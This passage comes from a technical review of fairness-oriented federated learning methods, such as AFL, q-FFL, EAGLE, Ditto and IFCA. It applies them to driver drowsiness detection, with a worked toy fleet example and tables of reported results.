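A model with two possible answers must be consistently wrong to score 16%. It may have given nearly everyone the same answer, which would be right for people whose images mostly had that label and wrong for the others. Much of the spread in scores would then reflect how often each person was drowsy in the data rather than how hard their face was to read. Separate miss and false-alarm rates for each person would have shown whether this happened.

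Dautov and Husom found no clear link between how many images a person had and how well the model worked for that person. This is weak evidence against the finding that FedAvg favours clients with more data, because the model was right about half the time, which left little benefit for the large clients to gain. Dautov and Husom likewise say that the poor results make it hard to draw conclusions about bias towards particular clients.

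### New drivers in studies from 2025 and 2026

Khoa, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Driver Drowsiness Detection with Spatial Self-Attention and Federated Learning*, reported better results and more detail about individuals. They point out that many drowsiness studies test on the same people they trained on, and that an earlier federated study that tested on different people reached only about 70%. They used videos that people recorded of themselves, one in each state of alertness. They trained on 42 people and tested on 12, half of whom were not in the training data.

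Their network concentrates on the eyes and mouth and follows changes over successive frames. The server compares the directions in which the clients' updates would move the model. If $g_t$ is the update from client $t$ and there are $T$ clients, that client's average similarity to the federation is

$$\bar p_t=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T}\frac{g_t\cdot g_u}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_u\rVert}$$

Each term is 1 if two updates point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server discards every client whose average is below a threshold, and gives the others more weight the more similar they are.

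With five clients of about eight people each, this method was 89.9% accurate. The same network reached 85.1% with FedProx and 75.0% with FedAvg, while centralised training reached 91.8%. Accuracy fell to 88.6% with ten clients and to 83.0% when each person was a separate client, the arrangement closest to a fleet of one-driver cars. Khoa and colleagues chose five passes over the local data per round because ten made training unstable. Dautov and Husom used ten, which may partly explain their failure.

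In the test with five clients, accuracy was 100% for all six familiar people. Among the six new people, it was 100% for three, above 90% for two and 73% for one. The perfect scores for familiar people are unsurprising because each person had only one video per state, so a model could learn to recognise the videos. The individual figures are hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy of 89.9%, because they would average at least 96% if each person had the same number of images. The individual figures may count only drowsy images and so leave out false alarms.

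Khoa and colleagues suggest that the person at 73% differed from the people in the training data, and they call for more diverse data or adjustments for individuals. Their similarity filter could work against this. An unusual person's updates are likely to point in an unusual direction, so the server may discard updates that would help the model serve similar people. If eight people share a client, the other seven dilute this effect, but if each person is a client, the server can exclude an unusual person completely. The filter raised average accuracy, but Khoa and colleagues don't report whose updates it removed.

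In June 2026, Guettas, Ayad and Kazar published *Lightweight 2D-1D CNN for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection with Federated Learning*, which includes a comparison that separates the effect of federated training from the difficulty of new faces. Their model analyses both eyes over time, and they tested it on the DROZY dataset.

| Training | Main test | People left out of training |
|---|---|---|
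| Centralised | 99% | 98.06% |
| Federated | 95.27% | 77.86% |

The federated model scored about four percentage points lower than the centralised model in the main test and 20 points lower on new people. The centralised model handled the new faces almost as well as the rest, so they were not especially difficult. A study that reported only the main test would have missed most of the gap. However, DROZY has just 14 people, so one or two unusual faces could account for much of the difference.

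### Whether any study measures demographic fairness

None of the federated studies examined here compares results by sex, age or skin tone, so none directly measures demographic fairness. The table covers the five that give the most detail about their drivers and clients.

| Study | What one client holds | Held-out drivers | Results for individuals | Drivers' demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindskog and colleagues | Random frames from many drivers | None | None | 57 men and 50 women |
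| Yuan, Su and Wang | One driver | 6 and 3 | A chart of every client | Not reported |
| Mujtaba and colleagues | One driver | None | None | Not reported |
| Dautov and Husom | One person | None | A chart of every client | Not reported |
| Khoa and colleagues | One to eight people | 6 | Figures for 12 people | Not reported |

Khoa and colleagues do describe some test participants in other ways. One wore glasses, two had headphones, one covered his mouth when drowsy, and two sat in dim light when drowsy. These details could help explain errors, but one or two people in each category are too few to show a pattern. Gül and colleagues, whose dataset is meant for future federated studies, give their participants' ages (19 to 63, with a median of 27) but not their sex or skin tone. They encourage researchers to report results for each participant before concluding a system is ready for use.

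The held-out groups of three to six people are too small for demographic comparisons, but existing recordings would allow a better test. Khoa and colleagues appear to have used the same collection that Grzelak and Brandao audited, so a researcher could reuse the audit's sex and ethnicity groups to test a federated model. However, only nine of the 60 people are women, and a random held-out group of six would include no women 36% of the time. Rotating the group so that each person is held out once would use all 60 people, but if accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the measured difference between women and men would still have a standard error of about five points.

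YawDD would give a more precise estimate of the difference between women and men, because it has similar numbers of each. If the variation were the same and each of the 107 drivers were held out in turn, the standard error would be about three points, small enough to detect a difference of six points or more. The researcher could then compare standalone, centralised and federated models, as Chang and Shokri did with census data, but test them on held-out drivers.

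## Training objectives that give more weight to badly served clients

FedTOP's server drops the drivers whose images the model fits worst. Other methods instead change the training objective to give badly served clients more weight. In the two-camera fleet, FedAvg settles at $w=0.1$, where the 90 cars with camera A have a loss of 0.01 and the ten with camera B have a loss of 0.81. Raising $w$ towards 1 lowers the loss for the B cars but increases it for the A cars. The methods differ in how far they raise $w$.

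### Agnostic federated learning

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, object that the clients that shape an ordinary average may be a different mix from the people who later use the model. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) therefore minimises the loss for the least favourable mix of clients:

$$\min_w\;\max_{v}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k\,F_k(w)$$

The weights $v_k$ cannot be negative and must add up to one. For any model, the least favourable mix puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so AFL minimises the highest loss in the federation. This minimax objective covers every mix of the clients that took part in training, but it doesn't cover cameras that were absent from it.

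Training adjusts the model and the weights together, in repeated steps:

1. Estimate each client's loss and slope from a few of its examples.
2. Move the model a little in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.
3. Raise each client's weight in proportion to its loss.
4. Adjust the weights so that they again add up to one and none is negative.

The final model is the average of the models from every training step. Mohri and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the highest loss approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.

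In the toy fleet, the A cars form one group with weight 0.9 and the B cars form another with weight 0.1. At $w=0.1$, a weight step of 0.1 raises the weights to 0.901 and 0.181, and the adjustment in step 4 lowers them to 0.86 and 0.14. $w$ then moves towards 0.14. The weights and $w$ keep changing in this way until $w=0.5$, where both groups have a loss of 0.25 and half of the total weight, so each B car counts nine times as much as each A car.

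The original experiments used two or three groups each. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Task | Hardest group | Result for that group, ordinary training | With AFL | Overall result, ordinary training | With AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting high incomes | People with doctorates | 69.6% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| Recognising clothes | Shirts | 71.2% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
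| Predicting text (perplexity) | Documents | 97.0 | 86.3 | 68.2 | 80.0 |

AFL improved accuracy for the hardest group every time, and on the clothing task it also improved average accuracy. On the income task, the hardest group was people with doctorates, who made up only 413 of the 32,561 people in the training data. In a population with that make-up, AFL would correctly classify about eight more people with doctorates and about 656 fewer of everyone else.

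AFL is also risky when each client has little data. The uncertainty in Mohri and colleagues' guarantee grows with $\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2/n_k}$. If 100 cars have 100 clips each, this term is 0.01 with equal weights, 0.03 if the weight is spread evenly over ten cars with the same camera, and 0.1 if one car has all the weight. Mohri and colleagues therefore suggest giving weights to groups of similar clients rather than to individual clients, and *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) does this for devices with only a few hundred examples each. A carmaker could group cars by camera and cabin.

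### q-FFL

The q-FFL objective, from Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, raises each client's loss to a power:

$$f_q(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's usual weight, such as its share of the data. The gradient of this objective is $\sum_k p_k F_k^q\,\nabla F_k$, so each client's weight is multiplied by $F_k^q$. With $q=0$ this is ordinary averaging, with $q=1$ doubling a client's loss doubles its multiplier, and with a very large $q$ the client with the highest loss dominates, as in AFL. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) therefore classes q-FFL as a compromise between utilitarianism, which maximises the total benefit, and John Rawls's difference principle, which puts the worst-off first.

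The training method, q-FedAvg, changes a round of FedAvg as follows:

1. Each selected client calculates the global model's loss on its own data, $F_k$, and then trains its copy from $w$ to $\bar w_k$.
2. It multiplies its change to the model by its loss: $\Delta_k=F_k^q\,L\,(w-\bar w_k)$.
3. It calculates $h_k=q\,F_k^{q-1}\lVert L(w-\bar w_k)\rVert^2+L\,F_k^q$.
4. The server subtracts $\sum_k\Delta_k/\sum_k h_k$ from the global model.

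$L$ is the inverse of the step size that works for ordinary training. Raising the losses to a power makes the objective steeper in places, and dividing by $h_k$ shortens the steps to match. A developer can then try several values of $q$ without searching for a new step size each time.

In the toy fleet, a B car's loss at FedAvg's solution is 81 times an A car's, so setting $q=1$ gives the B car 81 times the weight. This ratio shrinks as $w$ rises, and training settles where $0.9\,w^3=0.1\,(1-w)^3$.

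| Objective | $w$ | Loss, camera A | Loss, camera B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.456 | 0.14 |
| q-FFL, $q=5$ | 0.450 | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.21 |
| AFL (minimax) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

None of these is levelling down, because the B cars gain each time, but the trade-off gets worse. Going from FedAvg to $q=1$ adds about 2.4 units of loss across the A cars for each unit it removes from the B cars, and going from $q=1$ to minimax adds 6.3.

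Li and colleagues tested q-FFL on four datasets. The table compares ordinary training ($q=0$) with training at the value of $q$ they chose for each dataset.

| Data | $q$ | Average accuracy | Worst tenth of devices | Best tenth of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0 → 1 | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Vehicle sensors | 0 → 5 | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% | 95.7% → 94.0% |
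| Tweets | 0 → 1 | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Shakespeare | 0 → 0.001 | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The variance in accuracy between devices fell by 45% on average, and average accuracy hardly changed. The loss in average accuracy was much smaller than in the toy fleet, probably because large models can often fit unusual devices better without fitting the others worse. The best $q$ ranged from 0.001 to 5, so a developer has to train models with several values of $q$ and compare them on validation data.

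Li and colleagues also compared q-FFL with AFL on versions of the income and clothing tasks used to test AFL. For people with doctorates, accuracy was 73.0% with AFL and 74.4% with q-FFL, a difference smaller than AFL's variation between runs. For shirts, accuracy was 71.4% with AFL and 74.7% with q-FFL. Li and colleagues suspect that AFL's objective is harder to optimise because its slope jumps whenever a different client becomes the worst served.

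### When the highest loss comes from bad data

A high loss can mean that training has given a client too little weight, or that the client's images are unreadable or its labels wrong. Suppose camera B is so noisy that every model has an extra loss of 1 on its images. FedAvg stays at $w=0.1$, because adding a constant doesn't change the slope of the loss. With $q=1$, $w$ rises from 0.325 to 0.436. The minimax solution moves from 0.5 to 1, the value that minimizes the B cars' loss. This quadruples the A cars' loss to 1 without reducing the noise in camera B's images.

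Wrong labels are worse, because giving extra weight to a client that has them makes the model learn more of the errors. In one test in *FedPCA*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 among 50 clients, added noise to the images of a tenth of them, and changed labels at some of the others. They measured accuracy on clean and on noisy test images and reported the lower figure. When 80% of the labels were changed at 40% of the clients, FedAvg scored 59.0%, while FedGA, a fairness method that gives more weight to clients on whose data the model generalises badly, scored 41.2%.

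q-FedAvg did better than this argument would suggest, at 64.9%. It also beat FedAvg on skin images (43.4% against 37.8%) and was about level with it on brain scans. Label errors are therefore a real danger for reweighting, but the damage depends on the method and how strongly it reweights.

Wu and colleagues' own method, FedPCA, also measures how far apart the network places images that it assigns to different classes, which requires no labels. When the loss is high, the labels are probably wrong if the classes are well separated, and the images are probably hard or rare if the classes are poorly separated. The server sorts clients into three clusters by loss and separation, excludes the suspect labels, and gives more weight to clients whose images the network separates badly. FedPCA scored 81.4% in the test above, but it also used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that FedAvg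 did not use, so the sorting may not explain the whole gain.

In driver monitoring, this sorting could fail for the drivers the model serves worst. If a model confidently labels a narrow-eyed driver "drowsy" when the correct label is "alert", the classes look well separated and the loss is high. The server could then treat correct labels as errors and discard them.

### EAGLE and unequal loss gaps

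EAGLE, the method that Erraji and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, tries to avoid rewarding unreadable data. It compares clients by their loss gaps, $r_k=F_k(w)-F_k^*$, where $F_k^*$ is the lowest loss the client could reach with its own data. If noise adds 1 to both terms, the gap stays the same. The objective adds a penalty for every pair of clients with different gaps:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl[F_k(w)+\frac{\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}(r_k-r_j)^2\Bigr]$$

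The client weights follow from the slope of this expression. Because $F_k^*$ is a constant, $r_k$ has the same slope as $F_k$. Each pair appears twice in the sum, and each time it contributes $2(r_k-r_j)$ to the multiplier of $\nabla F_k$. Collecting these terms gives every client the weight

$$\omega_k=1+\frac{4\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}(r_k-r_j)=1+\frac{4\lambda K}{K-1}\,(r_k-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average gap. In each round, clients report their gaps and multiply their training steps by $\omega_k$, and the server averages the resulting models equally. Exact weights would require communication after every step, so clients use weights based on the previous round's gaps. Erraji and colleagues also rescale the weights so that their squares add up to one, because large weights can make training unstable.

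With $\lambda=1$, each B car has a weight of 3.9 and each A car 0.68 at FedAvg's solution for the toy fleet. Training then settles at $w\approx0.27$, with a loss of 0.07 for A cars and 0.54 for B cars. With $\lambda=5$, the initial weights would be 15.5 for B cars and −0.62 for A cars. The A cars' weight stays negative after the rescaling, so each A car trains its copy of the model to do worse on its own data, which can lead directly to levelling down.

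Erraji and colleagues tested a simple linear model on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with ten clients whose data differed strongly. A negative gap means an improvement over training alone.

| Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Accuracy | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.106 | −0.459 | 69.2% | 0.033 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 0.104 | −0.464 | 69.2% | 0.032 |
| AFL | 0.152 | −0.477 | 68.7% | 0.037 |
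| EAGLE, $\lambda=1$ | 0.073 | −0.381 | 68.7% | 0.020 |
| EAGLE, $\lambda=5$ | 0.203 | −0.245 | 65.0% | 0.020 |

With $\lambda=1$, EAGLE cut the variance by about 40% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The benefit to the worst-served client is much less certain. Its gap fell by 0.033, which is small compared with the reported spread of 0.170 for FedAvg and 0.123 for EAGLE. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026), a study of worst-client performance in language models, notes that the minimum over ten clients is a noisy statistic, and the same applies to a maximum. About 70% of the narrowing between the largest and smallest gaps came from the best-served client gaining less. With $\lambda=5$, the variance was no lower than with $\lambda=1$, and the largest gap, the smallest gap and the accuracy were all worse.

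The results are even less favourable on DirtyMNIST, the digits test in which a strong penalty left all five clients worse off than if they had trained alone. Every setting that brought the variance below FedAvg's 0.081 also made the largest gap worse than FedAvg's. With $\lambda=0.3$, the largest gap improved slightly, from −0.083 to −0.099, but the variance rose to 0.086. A developer who chose $\lambda$ by variance alone would therefore have harmed the worst-served client.

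### Core stability

Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, borrow a different test from game theory: could some of the clients do much better by leaving and training together? They define a client's utility as $u_k(w)=M_k-F_k(w)$, where $M_k$ is slightly more than the highest loss any model could give that client. A model $w$ is core-stable if there is no group $S$ of clients and no other model $w'$ for which

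$$\frac{|S|}{K}\,u_k(w')\ge u_k(w)\quad\text{for every client }k\text{ in }S,$$

with at least one client strictly better off. Half of the clients would have to at least double their utility to justify leaving, and a single client would have to multiply its utility by $K$. When $S$ contains everyone, the condition means that no other model would help some clients without hurting others.

If noise adds 1 to a car's loss under every model, $M_k$ also rises by 1, so the car's utility stays the same and the noise doesn't give the car extra weight. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) likewise describes the test as robust to poor local data, because multiplying one client's utility by a constant doesn't change the result.

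The condition guarantees a minority little, as the toy fleet shows. If $w$ can range from 0 to 1, the highest possible loss is 1, so $M_k$ can be set to 1. FedAvg's solution gives each B car a utility of 0.19. The ten B cars could raise this to 1 by leaving, about a fivefold increase, but a group that makes up a tenth of the fleet needs a tenfold increase for the solution to be unstable. FedAvg's solution is therefore core-stable, even though the B cars have a loss of 0.81. The minimax solution is not core-stable, because the 90 A cars could raise their utility by a third, from 0.75 to 1, and they need an increase of only a ninth. Even q-FFL with $q=1$ narrowly fails for the same reason.

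CoreFed, a method by Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, looks for a core-stable model by maximising $\sum_k\log u_k(w)$. They proved that this works when losses are convex. For neural networks, they proved only an approximate version, which rules out better models close to the trained one. The objective gives each client a weight of $1/(M_k-F_k)$, so CoreFed also favours clients with high losses. In the toy fleet, it settles at $w\approx0.22$. It would settle at about 0.15 if the developer set $M_k$ to 2 instead of 1, so the choice of $M_k$ affects which clients benefit.

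In the experiment on poor data, one of three clients had clean CIFAR-10 images, one had images with some added noise and one had images with more. Compared with FedAvg, CoreFed raised the noisiest client's utility from 1.42 to 1.95 and lowered the other two clients' utilities by 0.02 and 0.03. That is a good trade, but the experiment did not test the situation that motivated the method, in which clients with good data need protection from a client that no model can help. The experiments also compared CoreFed's model only with FedAvg's, whereas core stability concerns all possible models. According to Mukhtiar and colleagues, a later method called Rank-Core-Fed uses clients' rankings of models instead of utility values, which removes the need to choose $M_k$.

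### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *FAIRVAR*, Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025) compared several of these objectives on four image datasets, with 50 or 100 clients that all took part in every round. They tuned every method on validation data. They also proposed their own method, but had no obvious stake in how FedAvg, q-FFL and AFL ranked against each other. The table shows accuracy, followed by the variance between clients, for two of the tests.

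| Method | CIFAR-100, moderately uneven split | Tiny ImageNet, most uneven split |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 66.7%, variance 0.96 | 59.0%, variance 0.47 |
| q-FFL | 67.7%, variance 0.86 | 58.8%, variance 0.56 |
| AFL | 61.4%, variance 4.01 | 59.3%, variance 3.67 |

q-FFL was slightly better than FedAvg in the first test and slightly worse in the second. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the two were nearly identical. AFL usually had much the highest variance, which is possible because it minimises only the highest loss and does not try to make the others equal. It was not always a poor choice, though. On the most uneven split of CIFAR-10 it had the highest accuracy of all, 93.5% against 90.3% for FedAvg.

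q-FFL and FedAvg may have been so close partly because Kharaghani and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy minus a penalty for variance, which may have favoured values of $q$ with little effect. Their method, FairGrad, penalises differences between the slopes of clients' losses instead of the losses themselves. One version reached 70.8% on the CIFAR-100 test, with a variance of 0.77, but nobody seems to have repeated this independently.

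Other comparisons also support trying a good baseline first, though none of them involved drivers. In Erraji and colleagues' EMNIST test, q-FFL's results were almost indistinguishable from FedAvg's. *FL-MedSegBench* (2026) compared methods for training models to outline organs and lesions in medical images. It found that FedNova, which only corrects for unequal numbers of training steps, was among the fairest methods that train a single shared model. On images of polyps, FedNova's worst client scored 58.8% for overlap with the correct outline, against an average of 75.9%.

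### What a fleet would have to supply

All four methods need labelled data and the participation of the badly served cars. Beyond that, their demands differ.

| Method | What cars or groups report | What the carmaker must choose or know |
|---|---|---|
| AFL | Their loss and their update | Groups large enough to give reliable losses |
| q-FFL | A weighted update and one number, $h_k$ | $q$ |
| EAGLE | Their loss gap and their update | $\lambda$, and the best loss each car could reach alone |
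| CoreFed | An update and the weight to give it | $M_k$ for each car |

EAGLE is the hardest to use in a fleet. Erraji and colleagues assume that clients are always available and can estimate $F_k^*$ reliably, and they acknowledge that this limits its use on large numbers of small devices. AFL with cars grouped by camera is more practical, because a group's loss varies less than one car's and a single car with a dirty lens cannot receive most of the weight.

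A carmaker should check why a group's loss is high before giving that group more weight. Loss gaps help separate unreadable images from neglected ones, but they can miss consistent labelling errors. If one client always labels talking as yawning, a standalone model can easily learn that rule. $F_k^*$ is then low and the gap is large, so EAGLE would give more weight to the wrong labels.

A more reliable check is to have people review a sample of clips from volunteers in the group. If reviewers can't tell whether the eyes are open, the car needs a better camera, better infrared lighting or a clean lens. If they can tell but disagree with the label, the clip needs a new label. Giving the group more weight makes sense when the reviewers agree with the label and the model is still wrong.

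## Giving clients different models

Reweighting changes which clients a single model serves best, but the model still gives the same output for the same picture. Suppose half-closed eyelids mean drowsiness in half of all drivers and are normal for the other half, and nothing else in the pictures tells the two groups apart. The model must then give both groups the same probability of drowsiness, so the car will warn both or neither. Reweighting only changes the probability that training settles on, from 50% with equal weights to 75% if the first group gets three quarters of the weight.

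According to *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019), one model may not fit every client because the right label for the same input differs between clients or because the model is too simple. The toy fleet's model is too simple, whereas a larger network could recognise the camera type from the image and treat each type differently. A single model can also handle conflicting labels if it receives extra inputs. For example, each driver's usual eyelid opening would let it tell the two groups apart. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) presents such inputs and separate models as alternatives that developers can also combine.

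### Fine-tuning and Ditto

The simplest way to give clients different models is fine-tuning, in which each client continues training the global model on its own data after federated training ends. In the toy fleet, five steps of size 0.1 lower a B car's loss from 0.81 to 0.09. With real data, too many steps make the model memorise the client's few examples and forget what it learned from other clients. Some developers therefore retrain only the top layer (Iacob, Gusmão and Lane, 2023, *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?*).

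Ditto, from Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, limits forgetting with a penalty. Each client has a personal model $v_k$, which minimises

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k-w^*\rVert^2$$

where $w^*$ is the global model. With $\lambda=0$ this gives a standalone model, and with a very large $\lambda$ it gives the global one. With $\lambda=1$, a B car in the toy fleet ends at 0.7, with a loss of 0.09, and an A car's loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

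Ditto's penalty has the same form as FedProx's, but FedProx sends the resulting models to the server for averaging, whereas Ditto's personal models never leave the car. In each round, a selected car trains a copy of the global model and returns it to the server. It then separately trains its personal model for a few steps to reduce the value of the formula above. This requires more computing time and storage, but the car sends no extra data.

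The right $\lambda$ depends on how much data clients have. For a simple estimation problem without malicious clients, Li and colleagues proved that one value minimises both the average error and its spread across clients:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\tau^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, $n$ the number of examples per client, and $\tau^2$ the variance between the clients' true values. A client's own data have a weight of $1/(1+\lambda^*)$ in its personal model. If $\sigma^2$ is ten times $\tau^2$, this weight is 50% when clients have ten examples each and 99% when they have 1,000.

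The table shows their results on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, and on photographs of celebrities. The spread is the standard deviation across devices, in percentage points.

| Method | Handwriting: accuracy | Spread | Photographs: accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 80.4% | 11 | 91.1% | 19 |
| Standalone models | 62.8% | 15 | 69.2% | 27 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5% | 9 | 91.2% | 18 |
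| Ditto | 83.6% | 10 | 91.4% | 18 |

Both methods improve on the global model, but only slightly on the photographs, and accuracy is not clearly more even across clients with Ditto than with plain fine-tuning. Ditto's advantage is greater when some clients have bad data. When half of the handwriting devices had random labels, accuracy on the remaining devices was 76.2% with Ditto, 72.7% with the global model and 56.2% with the reweighting method TERM. Ditto therefore protects clients with clean data, but not a client whose own labels are wrong, because that client's personal model learns from them.

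Starting from a fairer global model does not seem to improve the fine-tuned models. Iacob and colleagues found that they did about equally well whether the global model was trained with FedAvg or with an objective that favours badly served clients.

### Shared layers with personal output layers

Clients can also share most of a network and each keep their own last layer. The shared layers turn an image into a list of features, perhaps including how far the eyes are open, and the last layer turns those features into a label. In the example of half-closed eyelids, two drivers could share the layers that measure eye opening and differ only in what counts as drowsy. *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) presents FedRep, a method that trains the shared layers on all clients' data and gives each client its own last layer.

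An output layer has far fewer adjustable numbers than a whole network, so a client needs fewer examples to train it. But the output layer can only use features that the shared layers detect. If those layers cannot detect eyelids from a rare camera angle, a personal output layer will not fix that.

### Letting clients choose among several models

Clustered training produces a few models, each for a group of similar clients. In the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), which Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, proposed, the developer chooses the number of models, and each round goes as follows:

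1. The server sends all the models to a random selection of clients.
2. Each client calculates every model's loss on its own data and chooses the model with the lowest.
3. The client trains that model on its data and returns it, along with its choice.
4. For each model, the server averages the copies from the clients that chose it.

Suppose the toy fleet starts with two models, at $w=0.2$ and $w=0.6$. The A cars choose the first and the B cars the second, and training moves the models to 0 and 1, where every car's loss is zero. If the models start at −0.5 and 0.3 instead, all the cars choose the one at 0.3. That model settles at 0.1, as in FedAvg, and no car trains the other. The convergence proof of Ghosh and colleagues therefore assumes that each model starts fairly close to the optimum for its group of clients.

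IFCA averaged 94.2% accuracy on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with one rotation and 50 images per client. A single global model averaged 86.7%, and models that each client trained alone averaged 63.3%. On pictures of objects with two rotations, the figures were 81.5%, 77.9% and 34.0%, in the same order. The IFCA paper does not report how much accuracy varied across clients.

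Rotations form unusually clear groups. Ghosh and colleagues note that on handwriting divided by writer, a similar algorithm did better than a global model but worse than several other methods, perhaps because writers don't fall into distinct groups. Camera types also form clear groups, but drivers' eyes vary continuously and are more like handwriting. The number of models also matters. In *Your Data, My Model* (2024), IFCA did about as well as a rival method on simulated data when it had as many models as there were clusters, but much worse when it had two models for five clusters.

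Sattler and colleagues let the server find the groups instead. It first trains one model until the average loss stops falling, then checks whether individual clients still have steep loss slopes in different directions. In the toy fleet at $w=0.1$, the slope is 0.2 for each A car and −1.8 for each B car. The weighted average is zero, but the server can use the opposite signs to separate the A cars from the B cars. If all the individual slopes were close to zero, it would not split the fleet, because separating compatible clients stops them from learning from each other.

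### FOCUS and fairness relative to a cluster

*FOCUS* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) combines clustering with a definition of fairness. A client's excess loss is the loss of the model it uses minus the lowest loss any model could reach on the same kind of data. Unfairness is the largest difference in excess loss between any two clients. As with loss gap parity, a client with unreadable images does not count as badly served merely because its loss is high.

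Their training method, also called FOCUS, gives each client a share in every model instead of having it choose one. After each round, the client multiplies its share in model $m$ by $e^{-F_k(w_m)}$ and rescales the shares to add up to one. If two models have losses of 0.2 and 0.9 on a car's data, equal shares become 67% and 33% after one round and 80% and 20% after two. The car averages the models' predictions, weighted by these shares.

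The table shows results for ten clients with rotated images. Lower is better except for accuracy.

| Method | Digits: accuracy | Largest difference | Highest client loss | Objects: accuracy | Largest difference | Highest client loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 92.9% | 0.363 | 0.616 | 65.4% | 1.115 | 3.275 |
| Ditto | 94.0% | 0.104 | 0.354 | 65.7% | 0.758 | 3.053 |
| FOCUS | 95.3% | 0.094 | 0.224 | 68.8% | 0.360 | 1.294 |

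FOCUS lowered the highest loss as well as the differences between clients, so it did not make clients more equal only by serving some of them worse. It did less well on restaurant and film reviews, where its highest loss was 0.257, slightly higher than the 0.253 of AFL, which trains a single model.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so Chu and colleagues estimated it by pooling the data of all clients in the same true cluster. They could do this only because they had created the clusters themselves. Erraji and colleagues add that the theoretical guarantees for FOCUS need very strong assumptions about the data. The definition also shares a weakness of loss gap parity, because a whole cluster of cars with bad cameras can look well served although none of the drivers gets reliable warnings.

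### Whether the worst-served clients gain

Personalisation often raises average accuracy but can lower accuracy for the worst-served client. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (Dehghanpour, Noori and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten methods in 11 tests on pictures of objects, with 20 clients. The table shows results for five of the methods, averaged over the tests.

| Method | How clients' models differ | Average accuracy | Worst client |
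|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Personal output layers | 83.4% | 77.0% |
| FedBABU | Personal output layers, with a separate personalisation stage | 87.6% | 55.3% |
| IFCA | Clients choose a model | 83.6% | 71.3% |
| PFedCS | Similar clients combine output layers | 87.9% | 81.7% |
| HDC-FL | Similar clients combine the other layers | 88.1% | 82.1% |

FedBABU raised average accuracy by four percentage points but lowered the worst client's accuracy by 22. Nearly all of the loss was at that one client. The four lowest clients averaged 73.8%, so the other three of these must have averaged about 80%, the same as under the baseline. PFedCS and HDC-FL improved both figures, which shows that the trade-off is avoidable. However, HDC-FL is the researchers' own method, and they themselves programmed all the methods they compared it with.

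IFCA also did badly in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026). On skin images, Jain's index of accuracy across clients was 0.945 with FedAvg, 0.951 with Ditto, 0.938 with FedRep and 0.873 with IFCA. The standard deviation between clients was therefore about 24% of average accuracy with FedAvg and 38% with IFCA. On a second medical dataset, accuracy was more even with FedAvg than with any of the other three methods.

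Clients with very little data seem to gain least from personalisation. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* tests Ditto on text classification, where the smallest client typically had about 20 examples. For the worst-served client, Ditto closed only 4 to 12% of the gap between a standalone model and FedAvg's much better global model. These scores came from a test set covering all clients' text, which favours the global model. On clients' own data, Ditto's results ranged from doing worse than standalone training to closing 23% of the gap. Iacob and colleagues likewise call personalisation inappropriate for clients with few samples.

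A driver with an unusual face and hundreds of correctly labelled clips could therefore gain a lot from a personalised model, while one with only a few clips may be better off with the shared model. None of these experiments involved drivers. A carmaker would also have to check whether personalisation makes the model worse for some drivers, since *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* warns that it can widen gaps that the server never observes.

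### A new driver gets into the car

On a new driver's first day, the system has no labelled drowsy episodes to use for fine-tuning or for training a personal output layer. IFCA and FOCUS can't properly match the driver to a model either, because both compare the models' losses, which requires labels. When Ghosh and colleagues tested IFCA on new clients, they used the test labels to pick each client's model. FedTOP's large gains for held-out drivers also depended on those drivers' labelled images.

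Ordinary driving doesn't supply the labels needed to fine-tune a model for each driver. If the car labelled all of it "alert" and fine-tuned on it, the model would reach the lowest loss by never giving a warning. A button to dismiss false alarms would supply some labels, but drowsy drivers may press it too, and drivers can't report episodes that neither they nor the car noticed, so most of the feedback would train the model to warn less.

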